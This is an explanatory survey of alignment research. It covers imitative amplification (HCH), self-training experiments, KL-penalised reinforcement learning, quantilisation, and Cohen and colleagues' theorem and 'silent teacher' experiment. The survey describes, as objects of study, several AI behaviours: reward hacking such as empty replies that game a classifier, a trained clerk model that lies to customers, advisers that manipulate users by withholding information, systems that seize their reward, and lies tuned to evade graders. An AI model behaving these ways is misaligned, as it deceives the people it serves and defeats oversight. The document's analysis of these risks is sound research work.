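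Christiano agreed that putting aligned parts together doesn't guarantee an aligned whole. He argued that a system becomes misaligned because some process in it searches for the wrong things. He wanted to start with weak agents that don't do this, combine them in a way that adds ability without adding such a search, and repeat. He accepted that if aligned people carry out a misaligned search, "we're back to square one". He thought the underlying disagreement was about whether people can divide difficult thinking into small pieces, and he hoped to settle it by experiment.

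Ordinary institutions provide some evidence for both sides. Nobody at an aircraft manufacturer understands every part of an airliner, yet its engineers can design one and care whether it crashes. But those engineers have years of training, and some of them understand how the main systems fit together. A helper who works for only one day may understand neither the whole nor her own part. Longer working periods would help, but they would also make each training example more expensive and bring back the problem of imitating somebody for a long time.

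Hubinger also admits that a tree may be unable to reproduce a flash of insight. If hard problems require one, imitative amplification can't compete with other ways of building AI. The method would then be useless for those problems but not dangerous, provided that the people in the tree give up when they get stuck.

### Safe or strong

When the people in a tree can't work out an answer, they might not give up. They could instead generate a huge number of candidates and ask each other which they like best. They would then be maximising approval themselves, even though nobody had trained a model to do so. One commenter feared that many problems couldn't be solved any other way, including how to split questions better than people already do.

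Suppose one candidate in 100,000 is wrong but more convincing than any correct answer. A person who compares ten candidates will see such an answer 0.01% of the time. A tree that compares a million will find at least one 99.995% of the time, and will choose it. The people's judgement is the same in both cases, but the larger search is far more likely to find an answer that they misjudge.

Hubinger would instruct the people not to run arbitrary programs, and one could also forbid them to search through arbitrary text. He argued that instructions that make the tree too weak reduce its usefulness, not its alignment. A commenter replied that alignment is easy by this standard, since one could tell everyone in the tree to answer only simple sums. A claim that HCH is aligned is therefore informative only if it specifies how capable HCH is. Hubinger conceded the point. He thinks real people with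 careful instructions are more likely to form a tree that is too weak than one that is unsafe.

Christiano had already described this tension, writing that more guarded people make the system less capable but more likely to reflect their interests. The commenter's point is a strong objection to using HCH's safety as a reason to build it, because the safety argument may apply only to trees that couldn't do the work people want from advanced AI.

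### A message that climbs the tree

Bad ideas can also spread up the tree. Someone deep inside it might ignore her question and instead write a stirring argument that the person at the top urgently needs to know something else. Her reader may be moved to pass it on, and so may the next. The messages that reach the top would then be the ones people most want to repeat, whether or not they are true.

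Let $p$ be the chance that a person starts such a message and $s$ the chance that someone who receives it sends it further up. If everybody asks ten questions, there are $10^d$ people at depth $d$, and a message from one of them has to get past $d-1$ others. The expected number arriving at the top from that depth is therefore about

$$p\,10^{d}\,s^{\,d-1},$$

as long as such messages are rare. Each extra level multiplies this number by $10s$. If people pass on 5% of these messages, deeper levels contribute fewer and fewer. If they pass on 20%, every level contributes twice as many as the one above it. So a tree of fairly sceptical people could still have a problem that gets worse as it grows.

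William Saunders, who worked on these schemes, described a version with a deliberate attack, in which a misleading philosophical argument or a threat corrupts one person and then spreads. One defence is to let each person read only a message too short to contain a harmful argument. But people who see one line at a time can't understand much of what they are doing, which makes them more like the man in Searle's Chinese room. Hubinger doubts that a tree with such short messages could do very much.

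Some writers worry less about carefully constructed attacks, because nobody in a tree of people is searching for them. Self-repairing habits of thought may be more common. For example, if a message drifts slightly from a popular slogan, readers who know the slogan may correct it before passing it on. Hubinger answers that the designers choose the people and their instructions, and can try to ensure that progress comes from people's reasoning and not from competition between catchy messages. He accepts that people in the tree might still follow a bad policy by accident or on purpose.

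### When the teacher outgrows the pupil

Even a perfectly safe tree might be impossible to copy well. According to a participant's summary of emails with Hubinger, Christiano and Saunders, Christiano saw a big problem if help makes the person more capable than the model being trained could ever be. He thought that copying her as closely as possible would then give poor results unless closeness was measured in a rather sophisticated way.

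This is the same problem the block-stacking robot had. The amplified person might give a legal opinion based on a thousand smaller answers, while the model can reproduce only her confident tone and the kind of conclusion she usually reaches. A model trained for approval could instead give the best opinion it can. This seems to be part of why Christiano and Ought, a research organisation that tested whether people can split up problems, moved from imitation to approval.

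The participant who wrote the summary suggested that the amplified person could simplify her answers, as a teacher does for a child, and then gradually make them harder. Whenever the model stopped learning, she would step back and try another method. This could work, but it limits each round to what the model can already nearly do. Someone would also have to decide what to leave out of the simpler answers, and might leave out the reasons for caution.

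### What repeated self-training has achieved

Recent experiments repeat a similar cycle with language models in place of the person. In *Beyond Self-Consistency*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3 models solve competition mathematics problems, then solve them again with their previous solution in view. The researchers used these solutions to train the models to do better on their first attempt, without giving them the correct answers. The table shows the average percentage of correct answers on five competitions.

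| Model size (parameters) | One attempt, before training | With repeated refinement, before training | One attempt, after training | With repeated refinement, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 34.8 | 39.7 | 42.0 | 50.5 |
| 4 billion | 55.8 | 64.3 | 61.9 | 69.6 |
| 8 billion | 60.1 | 66.3 | 64.2 | 72.2 |

So training transferred some of the benefit of longer thinking into the first attempt, and further refinement added more. The final scores were 4.8 points higher on average than those of the best rival method based on voting, given the same budget at test time. But the models trained on the test questions, though without the answers, so the scores don't show how well the gains carry over to new problems.

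Wu and colleagues also calculate where refinement stops helping. Let $f$ be the chance that another attempt fixes a wrong answer and $b$ the chance that it spoils a right one. If a fraction $a$ of the answers is right, the fraction after another attempt is

$$a' = a(1-b)+(1-a)f,$$

which settles at $f/(f+b)$. With $f=20\%$ and $b=5\%$, accuracy approaches 80% and stays there. In an idealised version of their training, after $n$ rounds the model's first attempt is as good as the original model's attempt number $n+1$. Training thus saves time, but its limit is what the original model would reach by refining its answer for ever.

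HCH has a similar limit. Christiano agreed with Yudkowsky that amplification can't do better than to "let the human think for arbitrarily long". He didn't consider this a strong objection, because he expected people to eventually reach good enough answers. Unlimited thinking time would be much less useful to a model that changes right answers to wrong ones about as often as it corrects wrong ones.

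Strozzi (2026), in *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound*, looked for signs that repeated training takes a model beyond what it could originally do. He used a small language for editing text, in which a program can check any solution exactly. A four-billion-parameter model trained on its own correct solutions, and the next round started from the improved model. On the easier problems, the share it could solve within eight attempts rose by 6.4 percentage points in the first round and 2.3 in the second.

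In all four of Strozzi's training runs, the trained model beat the original when each had eight attempts per problem, but the original did better when each had 64. He concludes that training made the model more likely to find solutions it already found occasionally, but did not enable it to find new ones. The experiment is small and the model never divides a problem among helpers, so it provides little evidence about whether doing so would let a model solve problems it otherwise couldn't. Strozzi also cites a study in which a model trained with much longer reinforcement learning solved problems that the original model never solved.

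*Recursive Language Models* (2025) studies a model that can divide up a task by calling on further runs of a language model. The researchers recorded a 480-billion-parameter model working this way and trained an eight-billion-parameter model to copy the recordings. The small model improved substantially after the equivalent of only 48 hours of training on one high-end processor. This supports the idea that a model can learn by imitation to divide up work. However, the small model learned from a teacher 60 times its size, not from an amplified version of itself, so it may simply have picked up the larger model's skill.

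These experiments test whether the cycle can add ability, which is easier to measure than whether it preserves a person's values. None of them includes a person whose values the training is supposed to preserve.

### Behaving like the person

Yudkowsky was interested in amplification largely because an *exact* copy of a person would avoid a common problem with rewards. Suppose a developer rewards an AI for writing a program that solves Rubik's cubes. She can check that the program solves them, but she can't easily check that it does nothing else, such as using the computer's memory chips to send secret radio signals. An exact copy of an honest programmer would leave out hidden features like this, just as the programmer would.

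The protection depends on how an inexact copy differs from the original. Yudkowsky would be fairly comfortable with a copy of Christiano that was exactly like him but five IQ points less intelligent. He would not be reassured by a copy that merely seemed human to a human judge, because it could do anything harmful that the judge wouldn't notice. He also thinks copying a person exactly takes more ability than outperforming them. For example, a program that plays Go so much like a historical master that scholars can't tell the difference is harder to build than one that would beat the master.

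Christiano agreed that people can't count on perfect copies. He hoped instead that a more capable overseer, made by amplification, could examine how a model reached its answer and spot harmful side effects. He also wanted methods for finding the situations where a model was most likely to behave badly. He wrote that if either proved impossible, he would be largely convinced that his approach was doomed.

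Hubinger later took a similar position. If all we know about a trained model is that it seems to behave like a man called Bob, he considers it "clearly not a safe model to amplify" and probably not safe to train at all, because it may be pursuing some other goal that happens to lead to Bob-like behaviour. He still thinks amplifying the real Bob would very probably be safe. He therefore wants a model that is actually trying to imitate the amplified Bob, so imitative amplification depends on solving inner alignment.

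Such a model could still be dangerous. If its goal is to imitate as accurately as possible, it may try to take over more computers to improve its accuracy. Hubinger proposes giving the model a goal that refers only to its own outputs, not to the state of the world, and a concept of "output" that stays the same whatever else it learns. He thinks agents of this kind are simple enough for training to find, though other steps are needed to make sure it does.

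Yudkowsky's main objection to plain copying schemes was that someone else will have built a dangerous AI by an easier route by the time anyone can copy Bob accurately enough to use him this way. This means that even a correct proof that HCH is aligned might come too late to help, though it doesn't show that the method is unsafe. The objection would matter less if governments could slow down the easier route.

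### A slightly smarter adviser

In 2025, Wyeth proposed another way to go beyond the person, which he developed with Abram Demski. He considered ordinary amplification unstable. In his plan, a person receives advice from an AI only slightly smarter than she is, under strict rules about which advice she may use. Developers then record what the two do together and train a successor to imitate the pair. The successor gets a slightly smarter adviser, and the process repeats. Wyeth relies on Cohen and Hutter for the safety of the imitation step, though he thinks most of the plan could work without it at a higher cost.

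The rules are meant to make bad advice harmless even if the adviser is hostile. Wyeth illustrates this with a choice between a guaranteed $6 and a gamble. The gamble picks one of ten coded numbers at random and pays $10 if a specified digit of the decoded number is 1. The person can't decode the numbers, but the adviser can decode some of them, and she can check its answers.

If the adviser shows that seven of the ten numbers pay, the gamble is worth at least $7 and she should take it. If it shows that only five do, she should be careful, because it may have decoded the other five and kept quiet about those that lose. On the most pessimistic assumption, the gamble is worth $5. But suppose she knows that the other five use a code too hard for the adviser to break. Then it can't have been hiding bad news about them. If each of them has an even chance of paying, the gamble is worth

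$$\tfrac{5}{10}\times\$10+\tfrac{5}{10}\times\tfrac12\times\$10=\$7.50.$$

At first, Wyeth would limit the adviser mostly to proving particular statements. A program would check each proof, and the user would learn only whether the adviser had succeeded. A hostile adviser could still mislead the user by choosing when to fail. Wyeth says most of the mathematics remains to be done, and he estimated about a 25% chance of catastrophic failure even if people carried out the plan correctly.

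In imitative amplification, the extra ability is supposed to come from people and their copies working together. Byrnes pointed out that in Wyeth's plan it comes from some other training method that can already produce smarter AIs, which the developers stop early each time. The advisers could therefore have any goals that the method happens to produce. Byrnes argued that if several had the same bad goal, they would all want the person to be manipulated and wouldn't need to make a deal. Wyeth thought that separate training runs were very unlikely to produce the same goal, and said that he wouldn't let advisers send each other messages. That reply is not very reassuring, because runs that use similar methods and data could easily produce similar goals.

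Byrnes also doubted that anyone could keep an adviser only slightly ahead. If an AI can learn as it works, a test of its hacking ability today is weak evidence of what it could do after months of studying computer security. In the dispute over continual learning, he argued that imitation doesn't capture the way people keep learning. If so, each successor would lack an ability that the original person had. Wyeth expects better imitation methods to solve this by the time AI becomes dangerous.

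Wyeth now doubts that the plan would work as it stands, because it is very hard to limit how much calculation a language model can draw on. A model may have done an enormous amount of calculation during training and stored the results. In the gamble, the person could then no longer be sure which codes the adviser was unable to break, so the five undecoded numbers would again be useless to her. Wyeth still thinks that the simpler problem of accepting advice safely could help researchers make progress on the theory.

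## What happens to the imitated behaviour under reinforcement learning?

Developers of commercial models mostly use a more direct method than amplification, which tries to get more out of a person by giving her help. They start with a model trained to imitate people, reward the results they like, and penalise the model for behaving too differently from the original. The penalty is meant to keep the model close to behaviour people would recognise while the reward improves it.

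### Tilting the imitator

Write $\pi_0$ for the imitator, $\pi$ for the policy in training, $R(y)$ for the reward for an output $y$, and $\beta$ for the strength of the penalty. Training looks for the policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[R(y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0).$$

The best policy is the imitator's own distribution, with each probability multiplied by an exponential of the reward:

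$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}.$$

Here $Z$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the formula with a Lagrange multiplier. A shorter way is to solve the formula for $R$ and put the result into the objective. This gives $\beta\ln Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$, which is highest when $\pi=\pi^*$.

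Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read the formula as an update on evidence, in which the imitator is the prior and the exponential acts as the likelihood. On this reading, the trained model roughly predicts what this person would probably have done, given that it turned out well.

Suppose an AI that imitates a clerk takes calls about a faulty product, and callers rate each call out of ten. The clerk usually explains the fault, which callers rate 5. Sometimes she stalls, which they rate 3. Once in a thousand calls, she falsely tells the caller that the fault has been fixed, which callers rate 10.

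| Penalty strength $\beta$ | Explains the fault | Puts the caller off | Claims it is fixed | KL from the imitator (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reward | 90% | 9.9% | 0.1% | 0 |
| 5 | 92.9% | 6.8% | 0.3% | 0.007 |
| 2 | 94.9% | 3.8% | 1.3% | 0.05 |
| 1 | 84.8% | 1.3% | 14.0% | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 3.9% | 0.01% | 96.1% | 6.5 |

When the penalty is strong, the reward makes the copy a better clerk than the original, but as the penalty weakens, the copy abruptly starts to lie. A developer who tested only $\beta=2$ might be pleased with the result and weaken the penalty in the hope of further improvement.

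The penalty does guarantee that if the imitator gives an action zero probability, the trained model will too, because no finite reward can make up for an infinite penalty. This guarantee is very useful if the imitator is right about which actions the person would never take.

### The best one per cent

Jessica Taylor proposed a different compromise, called quantilisation, in a 2016 paper. *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where she worked, summarises it. A quantiliser ranks the actions the imitator might take by how well they serve the stated goal, then samples from the best fraction $q$ of them, keeping their relative probabilities. With $q=1$ it matches the imitator, and as $q$ shrinks towards zero it approaches a maximiser.

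Let $p(a)$ be the probability that the imitator takes action $a$. The quantiliser rescales the top fraction to add up to one and drops the rest, so its probability $Q(a)$ is never more than $p(a)/q$. Now let $c(a)\ge 0$ be the harm that the action does. Then

$$\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a)\;\le\;\frac1q\sum_a p(a)\,c(a),$$

so expected harm rises by at most a factor of $1/q$. For $q=0.01$, if the imitator would cause a disaster in one decision in a million, the quantiliser causes one in at most one decision in 10,000. Nobody needs to know what $c$ is, which is the attraction, since a designer who could write down every harm could simply subtract it from the reward.

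The clerk example reaches the bound. False claims are 0.1% of the imitator's behaviour and get the highest ratings, so a quantiliser with $q=0.01$ makes them in 10% of calls, a hundred times as often as the imitator does.

Taylor also proved that no strategy with the same guarantee earns more reward. If a strategy took some action more than $1/q$ times as often as the imitator does, and that action were the only harmful one, the strategy would break the bound. A strategy chosen without any knowledge of the harms must therefore cap the probability of every action at $p(a)/q$. To earn the most reward within those caps, it gives the highest-ranked action its full cap, then the next, until the probabilities sum to 1.

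The guarantee weakens quickly when the system makes many decisions. Suppose a program buys or sells one share every minute, and the imitator would do either with equal probability. Another computer records each purchase as a 0 and each sale as a 1, and after a million minutes it runs the resulting file as a program. A quantiliser with $q=0.5$ at most doubles the probability of any single trade, but over a million trades it could still write a particular dangerous program, which the imitator would essentially never do. Applying the method once to the whole sequence restores the bound, but the single factor of $1/q$ then applies to all million decisions together, which leaves little room to improve any of them.

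Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, found that the guarantee requires a limit on how far the stated reward can underestimate an action's real value. If the stated reward can underestimate without limit but overestimate only by a limited amount, the best guarantee comes from plain imitation or plain optimisation. If there is no limit in either direction, only imitation has a guarantee.

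Carey then tested the method on three simulated tasks with deliberately bad rewards. One rewarded a hopping robot for leaning forward. Ordinary reinforcement learning exploited the reward every time, and the robot leaned forward and fell over. The quantilisers, which cloned only the best-scoring human demonstrations, did better than ordinary reinforcement learning on all three tasks. A quantiliser with $q=0.01$ also clearly beat cloning all the demonstrations on the hopping task, but quantilisers did somewhat worse than full cloning on the other two. These were small networks and simple games, so the experiments are better evidence that optimising a bad reward is harmful than that quantilising it is useful.

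### Picking the best of n

A commenter on *explained simply quantilizers* notes that sampling $n$ outputs from a language model and keeping the best is simpler than quantilising and almost as good. This method needs a way to score the samples but no further training.

Its KL divergence from the imitator has a neat formula. Suppose no two outputs tie, and let $u$ be an output's rank among everything the imitator might produce, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. For a single sample, $u$ is uniform. For the best of $n$ samples, it has density $nu^{n-1}$, so

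$$\mathrm{KL}=\int_0^1 nu^{n-1}\ln\!\big(nu^{n-1}\big)\,du=\ln n-\frac{n-1}{n}.$$

For a quantiliser, the divergence is $\ln(1/q)$. Best-of-$n$ also has the quantiliser's guarantee with $q=1/n$, because an action can be selected only if it is among the samples, which has probability at most $n\,p(a)$.

| $n$, or $1/q$ | Most that harm can multiply | KL, best of $n$ | KL, quantiliser | Average rank, best of $n$ | Average rank, quantiliser |
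|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 1.40 | 2.30 | 90.9% | 95% |
| 100 | 100 | 3.62 | 4.61 | 99.0% | 99.5% |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 5.91 | 6.91 | 99.90% | 99.95% |

The quantiliser gets slightly better outputs for the same cap on harm, as Taylor's result says it must. (The best of 100 samples falls outside the top 1% about 37% of the time.)

The table also shows why KL divergence alone is a poor guide to the risk of rare disasters. A quantiliser with $q=0.01$ has a divergence of 4.6 nats and can raise the probability of a one-in-a-billion event to at most one in ten million. But a policy constrained only to stay within 4.6 nats can raise it to about 25%. KL divergence averages over everything the policy does, so a policy can stay within the limit by behaving exactly like the imitator most of the time, while still making one rare event far more likely.

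All these methods also assume that the imitator's unlikely actions are ones the person might take. If the person is very predictable, a good imitator gives nearly all its probability to one answer. Much of the remaining probability may come from the model's own errors, and optimisation will favour those errors if they score well.

### A penalty measured from the wrong place

Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) study this problem in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*. They grant that a KL penalty can keep a system from doing bad things that a trusted person would never do, if developers measure the divergence from that person's actual behaviour. In practice, developers can only measure it from a prediction of her behaviour.

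A policy's distance from the imitator can be very different from its distance from the person being imitated. Training an imitator makes $\mathrm{KL}(\text{person}\,\|\,\text{imitator})$ small, so the imitator seldom rules out what the person does, but it may not rule out things she never does. Suppose she never deletes a customer's records, but the imitator gives deletion a probability of one in a thousand because its training data includes too little of her behaviour to rule it out. A policy that matches the imitator exactly, and so deletes records once in a thousand times, is at zero distance from the imitator and at infinite distance from her.

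Cohen and colleagues prove a result worse than one in a thousand for an ideal Bayesian imitator, which weighs every possible program by its length and by how well it has predicted the person so far. Their argument concerns what happens after an event $E$ that has never occurred before.

1. Take any program that predicts the person well, and build a twin of it. The twin predicts the same things until $E$ happens. After that, it predicts that she will do whatever earns nearly the maximum reward.
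2. The twin is only slightly longer. It needs a description of $E$, a description of the reward, and a short piece of code that searches for good plans.
3. Until $E$ happens, the twin and the original make identical predictions, so no recording of the person can count against the twin.
4. When $E$ happens, the imitator therefore still gives some weight to the idea that she will now seek reward ruthlessly. If the twin is $\Delta$ bits longer, that weight is at least about $2^{-\Delta}$.

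A policy that then really does seek reward ruthlessly costs at most about $\Delta$ bits of KL divergence in total, however long it lasts. In the paper's notation,

$$\Delta = K(U)+K(E)+K(v\,\xi)+d,$$

where $K$ is the length of the shortest program for something, $U$ is the reward to maximise, $v$ is the level of reward the policy aims for, $\xi$ is the probability the imitator gave to the history so far, and $d$ is a small constant. If $\Delta$ were 1,000 bits, the switch would cost about 693 nats. Spread over a million actions, this is less than 0.001 nats per action, which would look like almost perfect fidelity to the person.

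Cohen had used the same kind of reasoning to reassure Krueger that recordings would rule out a superhuman planner, because it predicts the person slightly worse at every step. Recordings don't rule out the twin, because it predicts her exactly as well until $E$. The two results are compatible, since an imitator that samples from its predictions will act on the twin with probability around $2^{-\Delta}$, which can be negligible, whereas a reward maximiser searches for the twin.

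More data helps little, because watching the person for longer affects the bound only by making simple events less likely to be new. Cohen and colleagues illustrate how slowly this happens by comparing the simplest thing that happened to you for the first time last month with the simplest thing that happened to you for the first time in your second month of life. They prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They also note that self-driving cars still meet new road conditions after enormous amounts of driving.

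Replacing KL with another measure of distance may not help. With total variation distance, which adds up the differences between the probabilities, the only actions that become more likely are the ones that maximise reward, even if the imitator copies the person perfectly. KL at least keeps the probability of an action at zero if the imitator would never take it.

The theorem assumes an ideal imitator that no computer can run, and it proves that a bad policy with a small KL penalty exists, not that training will find it. The term $K(v\,\xi)$ is hard to interpret, and Cohen and colleagues argue only informally that it is often small. The theorem is also a concern only if nearly maximal reward is bad. They think it would be for a capable system that could seize control of its own reward, but it wouldn't be for a program that plays chess.

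### The silent teacher

They trained a policy on top of Mixtral-8x7B, an open base model, to see whether anything similar happens in practice. The policy wrote a teacher's lines in a conversation, and the unchanged base model wrote the student's. A small classifier scored each student reply from 0 to 1 for how positive it was, and that score was the reward. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens.

Cohen and colleagues first tried the usual per-token KL penalty but couldn't tune it. Either the policy found a rewarding trick and the penalty failed to restrain it, or the penalty stopped it from learning at all. They instead built a network that could not exceed a fixed KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation.

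With a budget of 20 nats of divergence from the base model, the teacher learned to give empty replies. The student then did the same, and the classifier scored its empty replies as neutral, worth 0.5. The policy also switched from double to single line spacing so that more empty replies would fit. The divergence came almost entirely at the start, because once the transcript contained a few blank turns, the base model assigned high probability to more of them. With 10 nats, the teacher did the same less consistently.

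GPT-3.5, acting as judge, preferred the base model's teacher to the 20-nat teacher in 89% of comparisons and to the 10-nat teacher in 85%. Lengthening the conversations while keeping the same total divergence budget didn't weaken the effect. The 20-nat teacher was silent more often in the longer conversations, even though its average divergence per token was lower. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to monitor the total divergence over a conversation rather than the average per token.

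The experiment supports one part of the theory well: a policy can diverge from an imitator once to start a simple pattern, then continue it with little further divergence. The paper acknowledges that the experiment doesn't show the pattern was simple *because* it was optimal, which the theorem requires. The claim that the policy moved further from real people than from the model also rests on a guess. Ten nats corresponds to odds of about one in 22,000, and Cohen and colleagues find it implausible that one in 22,000 recorded conversations has a teacher who keeps saying nothing. They are probably right about conversations, but Mixtral learned from web text, where blank forms and broken transcripts are fairly common, so it may have been predicting its training data quite accurately.

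### Don't do anything I mightn't do

The paper's remedy is to measure the penalty relative to the cautious imitator that Cohen, Hutter and Nanda had designed. That imitator gives each action the lowest probability assigned by any of its leading candidate models, and it asks for help with the remaining probability.

The proof that this works takes one line. As long as the person's true policy $\mu$ is among the leading candidates, the cautious imitator's probabilities $\nu_\alpha$ are never higher than hers. A lower probability in the denominator means a larger divergence, so

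$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\nu_\alpha)\;\ge\;\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\mu).$$

Any budget that holds for the imitator therefore also holds for the person. If she would never delete the records, no policy with a finite budget can delete them.

The drawback is that the candidates may disagree so much that no policy fits the budget, in which case the system must be allowed to do nothing and ask for help. Nobody knows how to build such an imitator at the scale of a language model. Training several networks and taking the minimum would be a start, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to endorse it where a catastrophe is possible, because the networks might all make the same mistake. They also accept that staying near human behaviour may limit what the system can achieve, and aim for performance that is "decently-superhuman" and not catastrophic.

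### New abilities or old ones

How much imitation survives also depends on how much of the trained model's ability comes from reinforcement learning. If reinforcement learning mostly selects among things the imitator could already do, the model's behaviour is still largely imitated from humans.

The formula for the optimum suggests that the distinction is partly a matter of degree. Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, with $\beta=0.1$. The odds of a correct answer rise by a factor of $e^{10}$, about 22,000. A model that solved a problem once in a thousand attempts will now solve it 96% of the time, which looks like a new ability to anyone who tried the base model only a few times. If it solved the problem once in a billion attempts, it will still almost always fail. In practice it may not improve at all, because the model has to produce a correct answer during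 training before that answer can be rewarded.

In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, discussed below, Byrnes claims that language models get their abilities almost entirely from imitation, and cites three papers from 2025 that play down the role of reinforcement learning. In one, Yue and colleagues found that models trained by reinforcement learning on automatically checked answers solved more problems than their base models when each had a few attempts per problem, but fewer when each had many. In another, Karan and Du got much of the same improvement without extra training, by sampling from the base model in a cleverer way. Strozzi's self-training experiment showed the same crossover as Yue's.

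This crossover is surprising because, at the theoretical optimum, a reward for correctness makes every correct answer more likely by the same factor, so the trained model should never fall behind. The fact that it does suggests that real training favours the solutions it happens to find early and loses others. The commenter who recommended best-of-$n$ also says that common reinforcement learning methods seem to have trouble reaching the best trade-off between reward and KL divergence.

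The evidence against the selection view includes the study Strozzi cites, in which much longer reinforcement learning led to solutions the original model never found. Another reader reasonably objected to Byrnes's argument because developers now devote a growing share of training to reinforcement learning, so findings from 2025 may not hold for long. The selection view has good support for short runs on mathematics and code, but much less for the long runs used to train current frontier models.

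### Does the human starting point last?

In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), Byrnes accepts that today's language models are not ruthless and credits imitation for this, but he argues that it won't carry over to artificial superintelligence (ASI). He knows of only two ways an AI can achieve impressive things: imitating people who achieve them, or searching for actions that bring about some outcome. He thinks only search can go far beyond human knowledge, and that it is ruthless by default, turning "it's bad to lie" into "it's bad to get caught lying".

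He imagines sealing millions of language models in a box for thousands of years, hoping that they will have developed new sciences by the time it opens. For the reasons he gives in the dispute over continual learning, something would have to update their weights and select which new ideas to keep, or errors would pile up. He argues that this selection needs some objective, and that over the centuries it would dilute what the models had learned from people until almost nothing was left.

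The formula for the optimum gives this argument a simple form. A penalty measured from the original imitator never lets the imitator's influence vanish, and two actions with equal rewards keep exactly the relative odds that the person gave them. But suppose developers treat each trained model as the starting point for the next round. After $m$ rounds with the same reward, the policy is proportional to

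$$\pi_0(y)\,e^{mR(y)/\beta},$$

as though they had divided $\beta$ by $m$. Ten rounds at $\beta=5$, each of which looks mild, take the clerk's copy to the bottom row of the first table, where it lies to 96% of callers.

A more optimistic commenter thought it over 50% likely that a good character would survive. Developers could keep training the character alongside everything else, so that its share of the training never shrinks to nothing. The commenter added that people interpret new experiences through their existing values, which often reinforces those values, and that a model might check its own updates in the same way. Marks and colleagues defend the view that tuning mostly refines a character learned from human text, which also suggests that the starting point matters a great deal. Another commenter argued that reinforcement learning might produce a planner with roughly human goals,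 because it builds on a model of people.

Byrnes replied that continual learning needs some ground truth, and that a model which learns enough from it will end up maximising it. Whether that follows depends on what the ground truth includes. In the clerk's case, lying earns 5 points more than explaining. If character training takes 20 points off every lie that a grader detects, lying scores worse on average than explaining once the grader detects more than a quarter of the lies. The optimists are right that a lasting signal of this kind can preserve a character, even over many rounds of training. But training will still favour lies the grader tends to miss, which is Byrnes's point about getting caught. So the character is likely to last in work that someone can check, which excludes much of what a system that invents new fields will do.

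Neither side has tested what happens in the long run, and present behaviour is a poor guide to it. For example, if an agent trained this way broke into another company's computers during an evaluation, the cause could be the rewards, the imitated text or the design of the evaluation.
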